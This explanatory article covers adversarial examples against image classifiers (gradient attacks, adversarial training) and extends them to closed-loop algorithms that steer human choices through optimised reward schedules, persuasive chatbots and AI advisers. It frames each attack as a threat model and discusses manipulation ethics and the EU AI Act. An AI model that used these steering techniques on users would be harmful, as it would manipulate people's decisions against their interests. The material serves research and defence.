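# Adversarial stimuli that adapt to a person's responses: the threat model, and what research on adversarial examples says about it

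## Adversarial examples, feedback loops and human learning

An adversarial stimulus is an input that an algorithm finds by searching for whatever pushes its receiver towards a chosen response. Most of what researchers know about such inputs comes from studying machines. More than a decade ago, computer scientists found that changes to a photograph too small for the eye to notice can make an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) mislabel it. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

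The same kind of search can be run against a person. An algorithm shows someone a stimulus (a picture, a reward, a line of text), measures the response and uses the measurement to choose the next stimulus. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes such systems, built for laboratory tasks and tested on volunteers. The technique can also be used for friendly ends, and one of the systems was designed to produce a fair split of money between two players. An adversary here is the algorithm, or its operator, that pushes a target towards a goal the target does not share.

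### Attacking a classifier

Take a classifier f that maps an input x, for instance the brightness values of an image's pixels, to a label, and let y be the correct label. An adversarial example is an input x + d for which

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change d, and e is the adversary's budget, the largest change allowed. A common choice is the maximum norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, set e at 8/255, so no value may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The limit usually keeps the altered image looking unchanged to a person, which is why the new label counts as an error. When the target is a person, human judgment can no longer serve as that standard, so a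 wrong response has to be defined another way.

As written, the formula describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. An example is getting a radar operator to make as many mistakes as possible. In a targeted attack, such as getting a shopper to choose one particular brand, the adversary picks a label c beforehand, and the first condition becomes f(x + d) = c.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows, using only arithmetic, how invisible changes to an image can flip its label. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs one label if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the sum for this image is +6. Logistic regression, which converts the sum into a probability,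 would assign the first label 99.8% confidence.

Now the adversary shifts every pixel by 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps out of 255, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each shift lowers the sum by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10. The sum is now −4, and confidence in the first label has dropped below 2%. Random shifts of the same size would mostly have cancelled out, typically moving the sum by about 0.1.

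In general the sum moves by e × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The effect grows with n even though each pixel changes by the same amount. With the same weights, a 100-pixel image would need a shift of 1 in every pixel, the whole range from black to white, for the same effect. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on real data with a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on altered ones. The alterations were large, at a quarter of the brightness range per pixel, but people can still read such digits easily.

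A deep network has no single list of weights that gives the right direction, so the adversary computes the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and its gradient gives, for each pixel, whether raising that pixel would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by e in the direction that raises the loss, in one step. For a targeted attack, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the adversary computes the loss for the chosen label instead and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers it, which brings the output closer to that label. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) preferred a stronger search, projected gradient descent. It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient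 at each, and pulls the image back whenever a step takes it outside the budget.

Researchers still disagree about whether the arithmetic of the linear case explains the failures of deep networks, although the gradient search works whatever the cause. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the underlying assumption that a network behaves linearly near an input. It found more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric account, in which the set of images that a network confidently assigns to "cat" fills so much of the space of possible images that every picture of a dog lies close to it.

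It does require access, though. In a white-box attack, the adversary has the network's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the adversary can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A common workaround, called transfer, is to build the attack on a model the adversary does own and hope that it also works on the target. Transfer makes the attack less effective. One network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened still classified 64% of small photographs correctly under black-box and transfer attacks, against 46% under their strongest white-box attack. Nobody has the weights of a human brain, so attacks on people are black-box attacks. Many use a stand-in model, which the adversary fits to records of human behaviour and attacks in the person's place.

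The hardening came from adversarial training, which turns the attack into a lesson. At each step of training, an inner search looks for the change d within the budget that raises the loss most, and an outer step then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on that altered input. As a formula, the training seeks

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(θ, x + d, y) ],

where L is the loss and the average runs over the training data. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, using the one-step attack, cut a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network that has gone through such training is a robust network.

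Networks described as robust still make errors on some altered images. Researchers score them by robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard network with 94.8% accuracy on ordinary images had a robust accuracy of 0%, while one of the most robust networks they examined reached 71%. The 71% is an upper limit, because nobody can try every permitted change, and a stronger attack might find errors that the known ones missed.

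### From a single input to a loop

Steering a person usually takes a sequence of stimuli and responses whose order matters, whereas an attack on a classifier can require only one image. The adversary presents a stimulus, and the person responds, for example by pressing a button or handing over money. The system records the response, updates its estimate of what the person has learned so far, and uses that estimate to choose the next stimulus. The cycle then repeats.

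An adversary that works in this way is a closed-loop adversary. An open-loop adversary fixes its stimuli without seeing this person's responses. It may have tuned the whole sequence on data from hundreds of other people, much as an advertiser tests a campaign before buying airtime, but it cannot detect when this person responds unexpectedly. Dezfouli and colleagues built both kinds. Their closed-loop adversary used a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events forward from one step to the next, and chose each stimulus based on that summary.

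### A simple model of a person who learns

To plan a sequence, the adversary needs a model of how one outcome changes the person's next choice. The standard task for studying this has two options. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, defined a version that several later studies use. A person chooses 100 times, and after each choice learns whether it earned a small reward, but not whether the other option would have earned one.

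The adversary decides which options carry a reward on which trials, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over the session. Its success is measured by the target share, the percentage of trials on which the person picks the option the adversary is promoting. Neither option is better overall, so a natural baseline is an even split of choices, which gives a target share of 50%.

The simplest model of the person comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, set out its two parts. The first is a rule for learning. The person keeps a running estimate Q of what each option is worth, and after choosing an option and receiving reward r (1 or 0) replaces the estimate for that option:

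Q becomes Q + α(r − Q).

The term in brackets is the surprise, or the difference between the outcome and what the person expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that difference goes into the new estimate. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and researchers who study choice usually call it Q-learning.

The second part turns estimates into choices. Under the softmax rule, the probability of picking option A over option B is

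P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B))).

The person's choice depends only on the difference between the two estimates. The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the option that looks better almost every time. Studies that fit the rule to people commonly limit β to a modest range. For example, *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* uses a range of 0 to 10.

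An adversary can use up B's rewards on trials when the person is likely to choose A. Let α = 0.3 and β = 5, with both estimates at zero, so that the person is equally likely to choose A or B on the first trial. If the person picks A and gets a reward, Q_A rises to 0.3 and the chance of picking A again is 82%. (With β = 1 it would be only 57%.) If the person picks A again and gets nothing, Q_A falls to 0.21, and the chance of a third A is 74%, still well above even. If the adversary had placed a reward on B in that second trial, the person would not have seen it and Q_B would still be zero. The adversary would have used up one of the 25 rewards it had to give B without making B look any better.

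This example depends on placing B's rewards where the person will not look, and knowing what the person has just done helps with this. Dan and Loewenstein measured the advantage by simulating a Q-learner. With a rule-of-thumb schedule, which put the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, the learner chose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule, which assigns rewards to trials in advance, reached 64% after optimisation against the Q-learning model. An adaptive schedule, which assigns rewards trial by trial in response to choices, reached 70%.

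They then optimised both kinds of schedule for a different model of choice and ran them on the same Q-learner. The share fell by eleven percentage points to 53% for the fixed schedule, and by eighteen points to 52% for the adaptive one. Both drops were larger than the six points gained by adapting to responses with the right model. An adversary that observes every response can therefore still do worse than the rule of thumb if its model of how the target chooses is wrong.

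Q-learning is a rough model of people. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, collected choices from 880 participants in a task with four options and drifting rewards. The best Q-learning-type model predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not seen, where guessing would give 25%. A recurrent network, which could use the past in more complicated ways, predicted 68.3%. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 people and found that a fast working memory combined with a slow habit explained the behaviour best. Neither is standard reinforcement learning. Q-learning remains useful for seeing how an attack might work, but it is an incomplete model for predicting what a particular person will do next.

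### A target that does not hold still

A typical attack on a classifier changes the input but not the model, as Zhu (2018) points out in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which treats attacks as problems of steering a system over time. The adversary can therefore rehearse. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times around a single image, against the same network each time. An adversary can't repeat a first attempt on a person in this way, because a person can see a stimulus for the first time only once.

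A person changes during the attack, and an adversary can easily account for some of that change. In the worked example, the estimates changed with each outcome, but α, β and the update rule stayed fixed, so an adversary that knows the rule can calculate how the estimates will change. The stand-in model of Dezfouli and colleagues works the same way. They froze its weights while they trained the adversary, but its running summary of the session kept changing, so the model still learned in that sense.

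The harder kind of change is in the rule itself. People tire, get bored, or start to wonder why the smiley face keeps appearing on the left. Records of ordinary play may show tiredness, and a stand-in model can then learn its effects. In one long task run by Dezfouli and colleagues, people made more errors in the later trials even without an adversary. But the records used to train a stand-in model generally come from sessions without manipulation, so they contain few, if any, examples of how people behave once they suspect they are being manipulated. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge more generally that an adversary can push the model into situations absent from its training data, where it will predict human behaviour poorly.

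Reward schedules can steer people only because people learn from rewards, so the ability to learn does not necessarily make them safer than classifiers. Adapting may help a person escape an attack or make the attack more effective, and a closed-loop adversary can adapt too. Research on machines has established that deliberate search finds failures that random noise misses, that attacks often transfer from one model to another, and that training on attacks reduces the damage. Nearly all of this research concerns targets that stay fixed while the adversary works, and it is an open question how much of it holds for a target that the attack itself is changing.

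## Writing down the threat model

Whether a person can withstand an adversary depends on what the adversary can do. A threat model specifies the adversary's goal, its knowledge of the target, the actions it can take, the limits on those actions and the time available. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that most research on defences against adversarial examples had not specified a threat model. They found well over fifty papers that shared the same rules, often unstated: the adversary receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing one.

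Researchers had often justified work on adversarial examples with the case of a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants cars to crash can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Similarly, a shop that wants customers to choose one brand can put the other brands on a high shelf, and if that works, an optimised sequence of offers adds little to the threat.

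### What to specify

For a human target, eight entries cover most of what a reader needs to interpret a result: goal, knowledge, permitted actions, budget, horizon, what the experimenter measures, the success metric and the baseline. Dan and Loewenstein's two-option reward task provides an example of each.

The goal is the response that the adversary wants, here as many choices of the promoted option as possible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts goals by the kind of damage. An availability attack stops a system from serving its users, an integrity attack makes its outputs serve the attacker, and a privacy attack extracts information. The taxonomy is for AI systems, but its categories carry over to people fairly well. Flooding a radar operator with false alarms until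 they stop checking them attacks availability, while steering a choice attacks integrity. A closed-loop adversary may also violate privacy, because it has to find out what influences this particular person.

The entry on knowledge should separate what the adversary knew beforehand from what it can observe during the session. Vassilev and colleagues describe grey-box attacks, which fall between white-box and black-box attacks. In these, the attacker may know a model's architecture, for example, but not its parameters. An adversary that knows people learn roughly as Q-learning describes, but doesn't know this person's learning rate, is in much the same position. Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first. If the adversary has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. For a person, the equivalent is having been warned or having played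 before.

The adversary's permitted actions need more care to define. The NIST taxonomy separates evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model, from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the data that a model learns from. This distinction largely disappears when the target is a person, because a message midway through a conversation prompts a reply and also changes how the person reads the next message. A threat model for people should therefore assume that any stimulus may do both. In the reward task, the adversary may decide only which trials carry rewards. Its budget is 25 rewards for each option, and its horizon is 100 trials.

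The remaining entries concern measurement. The experimenter records the choice on each trial, calculates the target share, and compares it with the share expected without an adversary. Gilmer and colleagues describe a useful check on this comparison, the test set attack, in which the adversary submits unmodified inputs and hopes for a mistake. This sometimes works against any system with an error rate above zero, so an attack should be credited only with what it achieves beyond that. People have habits as well as error rates, so if 60% of choices would go to the left-hand button anyway, an adversary that promotes that button gets a target share of 60% without having any effect.

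### The person as a controlled system

These entries fit into a single optimisation problem. Engineers use problems of this form, called optimal control, to steer aircraft and chemical plants, and Zhu applied it to attacks on machine learning. Let x(t) be the person's state at step t, which includes everything that affects the next response: estimates of what each option is worth, tiredness, suspicion. Let u(t) be the stimulus and a(t) the response. Then

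a(t) is drawn from π(a | x(t)), and

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), a(t)).

The policy π gives the probability of each response in a given state, and f describes how the stimulus and the response together change the state. (If the person sees the stimulus before responding, as with a picture, π depends on u(t) too.) The adversary chooses its stimuli so as to

maximise the expected value of g(a(1)) + … + g(a(T)),

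with every u(t) in U, and c(u(1)) + … + c(u(T)) ≤ B.

Here g is the adversary's gain from a response, U is the set of permitted stimuli, c is the cost of a stimulus, B is the budget, and T is the horizon.

In the reward task, the simplest state is the pair of estimates Q_A and Q_B. The stimulus u(t) specifies which options carry a reward on trial t. The function f is the Q-learning update, and π is the softmax rule. The gain is 1 when the person picks the promoted option and 0 otherwise, so the target share is the total gain divided by 100. The budget is two exact counts instead of a ceiling.

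An open-loop adversary solves this problem by finding a list of stimuli, and a closed-loop adversary solves it by finding a rule that picks each stimulus. Neither can observe x(t) directly, which makes attacks on people different from much of the work on machines. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019), the attacker sees the learner's current model at every step and knows its learning rule. The only thing the attacker does not know is what data will arrive next.

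Setting T = 1 gives back the ordinary adversarial example. The state has no time to change, and the adversary has one stimulus to choose, an image z plus a change d with ‖d‖ ≤ e. If the gain is 1 for any response other than the correct label y, the problem becomes

maximise over d the probability that the response to z + d is not y.

A classifier h always gives the same response to the same input, so this probability is either 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when some permitted d makes h(z + d) ≠ y, which is the definition of an untargeted attack. Zhu writes the one-step case slightly differently, with the image as the state. The adversary looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and incurs an infinite penalty if the label stays the same.

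With many steps, the same problem describes an attack on a learner. In Zhu's version the state is the learner's weights w(t), each stimulus is a training example, and f is one step of gradient descent:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇ℓ(w(t), u(t)),

where ℓ is the learner's loss on that example and η the size of the step. The adversary picks examples, in order, so that the weights end up near a target of its choosing. Each example is judged by where it leaves the learner, and a stimulus that gains nothing immediately can be worth its cost if it prepares the ground for a later one.

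Zhu also treats the case closest to the reward task. An adversary intercepts each reward r on its way to a learner and passes on r + u. It tries to minimize a total that grows by u² with each change and by a penalty λ whenever the learner picks an option other than the promoted one. With λ = 1, a change of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 0.25 unwanted choices on average. This adversary has no fixed budget, whereas Dan and Loewenstein's does. Success rates from the two arrangements are not comparable unless the researchers also report how much the adversary intervened.

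Zhu notes that the scheme requires the cost of the actions to add up over the steps. This limitation matters a good deal for people, because suspicion probably does not add up that way. Six unrewarded choices may look odd in a row but not when spread over a session. Suspicion can be included in the state x(t), but then somebody has to model it.

Knowledge and horizon also interact. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by planning with an estimate of the future data instead of the truth. The loss is at most

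γCε / (1 − γ)²,

where C is the largest possible cost per step, ε is the error in the estimate, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that each step carries relative to the one before. The worst possible total cost is C/(1 − γ), so as a share of that total the limit is γε/(1 − γ). Take an error of ε = 0.01. An attacker who looks about ten steps ahead (γ = 0.9) loses at most 9% of the worst possible total. For one who looks about a hundred steps ahead (γ = 0.99) the figure is 99%, which guarantees next to nothing. The actual loss may be much smaller. But the theorem assumes that the attacker knows the learning rule exactly, and nobody has that knowledge of a person.

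### Budgets that suit human senses

Pixel norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle, yet for most images it is a large change by any of the usual norms. Two altered versions of a photograph can be the same distance from the original while one looks untouched and the other ruined. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for one. Pixel norms don't apply at all to stimuli such as conversations or sequences of rewards.

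Gilmer and colleagues instead propose describing the set of inputs an attacker may use, and they distinguish five such sets. The strictest allows only inputs that nobody could tell from the original. The second allows changes that preserve the content, so someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or re-film it as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight. The third allows any "non-suspicious" input, meaning one that looks genuine, so a banned visitor can wear any disguise that passes for a real face. The fourth allows any input that serves a required purpose, so spammers can write whatever they like as long as the message still delivers the advertisement. The fifth has no constraint, as when a thief uses a fake face to unlock a stolen phone.

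The people in these examples are guards, customers or bystanders, but the same sets also apply when a person is the target. A reward schedule fits the non-suspicious rule, because the attacker can use any sequence that the player takes for ordinary luck. A sales chatbot resembles the spammer.

The set of changes an attacker is allowed to make can decide the result. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits despite pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and other researchers failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, by any amount, and left the digits legible. The network's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the network, usually within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of how it worked.

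If a threat model requires that people not notice the changes, this has to be tested with people. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that recolour or regenerate photographs with no limit on how much the pixels change. Earlier papers had claimed that such changes were imperceptible. Each of 346 online participants rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

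Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which assumes that the ratings differ by more than a set margin unless there is enough evidence that they don't. An ordinary significance test would have been unsuitable, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. They set the margin at 0.2 points, based on how much the ratings of unaltered photographs varied between their first three experiments. All six attacks failed the equivalence test, with gaps of 1.1 to 2.7 points.

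The researchers expected the three attacks built on modern image generators to beat the three that only changed colours. The generator attacks mostly did, although the simplest colour attack did about as well as one of them. The attack that people found hardest to spot fooled the classifier in only 8% of attempts. The most successful attack fooled it in 92% and had the widest gap. Automated measures of image quality ranked that attack first, so they cannot replace the human check.

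The participants knew that some images were modified and had practised finding them, so the gaps apply to alert viewers. The attacks may also have had to make larger changes because the classifier was a robust network. Someone scrolling through a shop's website might miss much more, so a threat model should state whether the viewer is alert or browsing casually.

In the two experiments whose fakes were among the more convincing, participants also rated the real photographs lower, at 0.6 and 0.7 instead of 0.9 to 1.0, and took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. Good fakes seem to have made people doubt all the images. An adversary that shows one person many stimuli therefore can't treat the chance of detection as independent for each one.

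### Errors without a correct label

Gilmer and colleagues explain that the pixel norm makes it easy to judge a classifier by human standards, because a person has already labelled the original picture and every picture close enough to it is given the same label. Fazlija and colleagues put human judgment into the definition, counting an altered image as adversarial only if most people would still give it the original label and the classifier does not.

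This definition doesn't work when the target is a person, because it treats the majority's answer as correct. If an altered picture of a dog leads most people to answer "cat", their answer doesn't count as an error.

Sometimes the standard can instead be a fact, such as the number of dots on a screen or which of two otherwise identical loans is cheaper. When there is no such fact, the natural substitute is what people would have done without the adversary, which has to be estimated from a control group. But this standard counts every influence as an error, including good medical advice.

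A study can also measure how much the stimuli harm the person's own interests. In the reward task, someone who knew the schedule could collect up to 50 rewards, and the experimenter can count how many the player got. But a person can be thoroughly steered and lose nothing, because, as Zhu observes, an adversary's goal need not be the exact opposite of the learner's, and the option it promotes is not necessarily the worst one. Experimenters can also disclose everything afterwards and ask whether people stand by their choices, although embarrassment may bias the answers. None of these measures can replace the others, so a study should fix its standard beforehand and report losses separately from the target share.

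### Manipulation, persuasion and teaching

Zhu notes that the control problem applies equally to machine teaching, in which a teacher picks examples that bring a learner to the right model quickly. Every equation above still holds if the correct weights replace the attacker's target weights. Distinguishing a tutor from a manipulator therefore requires facts outside the equations, such as whether the person shares the goal or knows about the influence.

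Philosophers disagree about which of these facts matter. Some hold that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Others see it as trickery that induces a false belief or a misplaced desire or emotion. Some stress pressure short of coercion, such as guilt or nagging, and some hold that the influence must be hidden.

Whether the reward schedule counts as manipulation depends on the definition. A player who sees option A pay off and picks it again is reasoning sensibly from the evidence, so it is hard to say that the adversary bypassed reason. But the adversary did trick the player, by selecting that evidence to support the false conclusion that A is the better option. If the experimenter announces that the rewards are rigged and players still drift towards A, the influence is no longer hidden, but many people would still call it manipulation.

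Every account of manipulation has cases it handles badly. A manipulator can use only true statements and sound reasoning, for instance by telling one friend exactly what another said in order to start a quarrel. People often recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. The trickery account perhaps fits adversarial stimuli best, because it explains why a teacher who shows unrepresentative examples is not manipulating, since the student ends up with a truer belief. Experimenters can also test it by asking players at the end which option paid more often, and by running a second group that knows about the rigging. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* reports a scheme by the legal scholar Théo Antunes that likewise separates persuasion, which seeks to convince by logical reasoning, from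 manipulation and deception.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, under certain conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out these conditions, drawing on the European Commission's guidelines. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where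 they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely.

Because an effect is enough, the ban can apply to an optimiser that finds a manipulative sequence nobody intended. The guidelines make an exception if the effect is incidental and the provider took appropriate precautions. They also apply the ban to techniques that people know about but cannot resist, so the law does not require the influence to be hidden. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, including emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate.

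The harm condition requires far more harm than a typical laboratory task measures. An adversary that moves the target share from 50% to 70% with a few pennies at stake has changed behaviour but done no significant harm. Like a good threat model, the legal test does require a baseline, since it covers decisions that people "would not otherwise have made".

These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the guidelines that interpret them are not binding (Radel-Cormann, *Prohibited AI practices*, 2025). Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover (Evans and Nance, *Prohibited Practices under the AI Act*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left both provisions on manipulation unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados,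 *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). It also made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of providers that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model and providers whose AI is part of a very large online platform. Providers of persuasive chatbots and adaptive feeds will often fall into one of these groups.

### Four threat models

The table fills in the eight entries for four kinds of attack. The limits and lengths in the last two columns are invented for illustration.

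| Entry | Altered image | Reward schedule | AI adviser's explanation | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Viewer labels a dog "cat" | Person picks option A | Person accepts wrong advice | Person moves towards one side of an issue |
| Knowledge | Classifiers as stand-ins; nothing about this viewer | Stand-in model; this person's choices so far | Correct answers; which advice this person has accepted | Conversation so far; age and stated views |
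| Permitted actions | Change pixel values | Decide which trials carry rewards | Choose the explanation, but not the advice | Write messages |
| Budget | Largest change per pixel; a limit on noticeability, checked with people | Exactly 25 rewards per option | 60 words, no false statement about the evidence | 10 messages, no false statements |
| Horizon | One picture | 100 trials | 40 cases | One conversation, with a follow-up after a month |
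| Measured | Label and response time | Choice on each trial | Answer before and after the advice | Opinion from 0 to 100, before and after |
| Success metric | Share who answer "cat" | Target share | Share of wrong advice accepted | Average shift towards the favoured side |
| Baseline | Original picture; an equally large change without a target | Same rewards in random order | Same advice without an explanation | Conversation on another subject |

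Conventional threat models fit the adviser worst, because the attack passes through a machine before it reaches the person. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. In their model, which they tested in simulation, the changing state is the person's trust in the adviser. Conspicuous errors lower that trust, and once the person stops consulting the adviser, the attacker can no longer influence them. Correct advice rebuilds trust and may let a later error pass unchecked. Reliance also depends on the stakes, the time pressure and the person's confidence in their own judgment. A threat model for an adviser should therefore include how much correct advice comes before the attack and how much effort it takes the person to check.

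A result can be impossible to interpret if the threat model leaves out an entry. For example, Dan and Loewenstein's adaptive schedule reached a target share of 70% with a simulated Q-learner. Without the budget, a reader can't tell whether 70% is a good result. If the adversary could reward every choice of A and none of B, the learner from the earlier example, with α = 0.3 and β = 5, would settle at choosing A about 99% of the time, and 70% would be a poor result. Without the baseline, a reader can't rule out that the learner already preferred A. The horizon matters because a schedule that puts the target's rewards at the start will look better over the first 30 trials than over all 100.

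The entry on knowledge most affects how the result should be interpreted. The 70% depended on having the right model of the learner, and with the wrong one the adaptive schedule did slightly worse than the fixed one. In principle this should not happen, since an adaptive adversary can always ignore the responses and play the fixed schedule. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for results in which a target appears more robust against a strictly more powerful adversary. They treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, for instance a search that got stuck, and report that later tests had found 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors believed. If a study finds that people resist a closed-loop adversary better than an open-loop one, the first explanation to consider should be a flaw in the adversary's model or its search.

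## Building a stand-in model of the person

Finding an effective stimulus takes many attempts, and an attacker gets few with a person. Attackers of machine-learning models face a version of this problem. In the most restrictive kind of black-box attack, the attacker submits an image (a "query") and gets back only a label, with no confidence score to show whether the last change helped. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, describe the number of queries as a major obstacle to using such attacks in practice.

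Current methods need hundreds or thousands of queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared six targeted attacks, allowing each 500, 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives fewer than 100 queries as an example of a tight budget.

A session of the reward task produces 100 noisy responses. A person who is equally inclined to choose A or B will pick A on about half the trials, and measuring that inclination with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes all 100 responses, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The session would therefore yield one rough measurement, and the person would have changed before it was finished.

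Dezfouli and colleagues considered training their adversary directly on people but judged it unfeasible, and the number of sessions they needed supports that judgment. For the reward task, they tried 18 combinations of training settings, tested each at nine points during training (the last after 900,000 iterations), and ran 2,000 simulated sessions at every point. Picking the best adversary therefore took 324,000 sessions, not counting the training itself. At the 40 cents they paid each volunteer, running those sessions with people would have cost about $130,000 in basic fees.

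Knowledge acquired beforehand can replace some of the queries. Yuan and colleagues tested patterns of pixel changes derived from a second photograph. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, patterns from a photograph of an unrelated class produced the label the attacker wanted only 0.5% of the time, at any strength. Patterns from a photograph of the desired class did so 10% of the time. Xu and colleagues used gradients from other networks to guide the search. With a stand-in model, the adversary runs the whole search on the model and only then presents stimuli to the person.

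### A small network trained on ordinary play

Dezfouli and colleagues called their stand-in the learner model. On each trial, it takes in the person's previous choice, the reward that followed, and what is now on the screen. It combines these with its internal state, a short list of numbers carried over from the previous trial, to produce a new state x(t). A softmax layer then turns x(t) into a probability for each available choice. The network is a gated recurrent unit, which has adjustable gates that control how much of the old state to overwrite.

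Training adjusts the weights Θ so that the model gives high probability to the choices people actually made. The loss is

L(Θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log πₙ,ₜ(aₙ,ₜ),

where aₙ,ₜ is the choice of person n on trial t and πₙ,ₜ is the probability the model gave it. A choice to which the model gave 80% adds 0.22 to the loss, one at 50% adds 0.69, and one at 10% adds 2.3. A model that always splits its prediction evenly between two options therefore scores 0.69 per choice, which is a useful figure to keep in mind when reading papers in this field.

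The state holds one number per cell, and Dezfouli and colleagues considered networks with only 3, 5, 8 or 10 cells. They chose among these sizes by ten-fold cross-validation: they divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine, measured the loss on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They used the same procedure to decide when to stop training, since a network that trains for too long starts to memorise the quirks of its data. They then trained a final model on all the data, using the best size and stopping point.

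For the reward task, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used records of 484 people, which Dan and Loewenstein had published, and the procedure selected a network of 10 cells. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* also lists the sizes for their other tasks. A task in which people press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones needed 8 cells, with 770 people in the training data. A ten-round investment game needed 3, with 232 people. A model of simulated Q-learners in the reward task needed 5. Ten was the largest size the procedure could select, so a bigger network might have predicted people better, but the researchers kept the networks small to limit errors in situations the model had not seen.

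All of these people had played without an adversary. This is convenient because such records often exist already, and one model can be used to train several adversaries. In the investment game, the researchers used the same learner model to train one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to equalise the players' earnings. But such a model describes only the kind of people in the records. For the key-pressing task, the researchers kept only players who had made fewer than 32 errors, so that model represents fairly careful players.

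The model also uses the same weights for everyone. It starts a session in the same internal state for a fast learner and a slow learner, and only their choices can make those states differ. A session of ten rounds leaves little time for that.

The learner model has two uses. While the adversary trains, the model simulates the person by drawing a choice from its own probabilities, receiving the reward, updating its state and repeating. This requires realistic behaviour over a whole session. In the experiment, the person makes the choices and the model only tracks them, so that a closed-loop adversary can read its state. This requires only that the state be a good summary of what the person has done so far, so a model can be good for one use and bad for the other.

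### Explicit rules

The older alternative is to specify the learning rule by hand, as in a Q-learning model. This model has two parameters to fit, the learning rate and the inverse temperature, so a modest amount of data is enough, and its predictions are easy to explain. It also gives a definite prediction for any sequence of rewards, including sequences nobody has played, though that prediction may be wrong.

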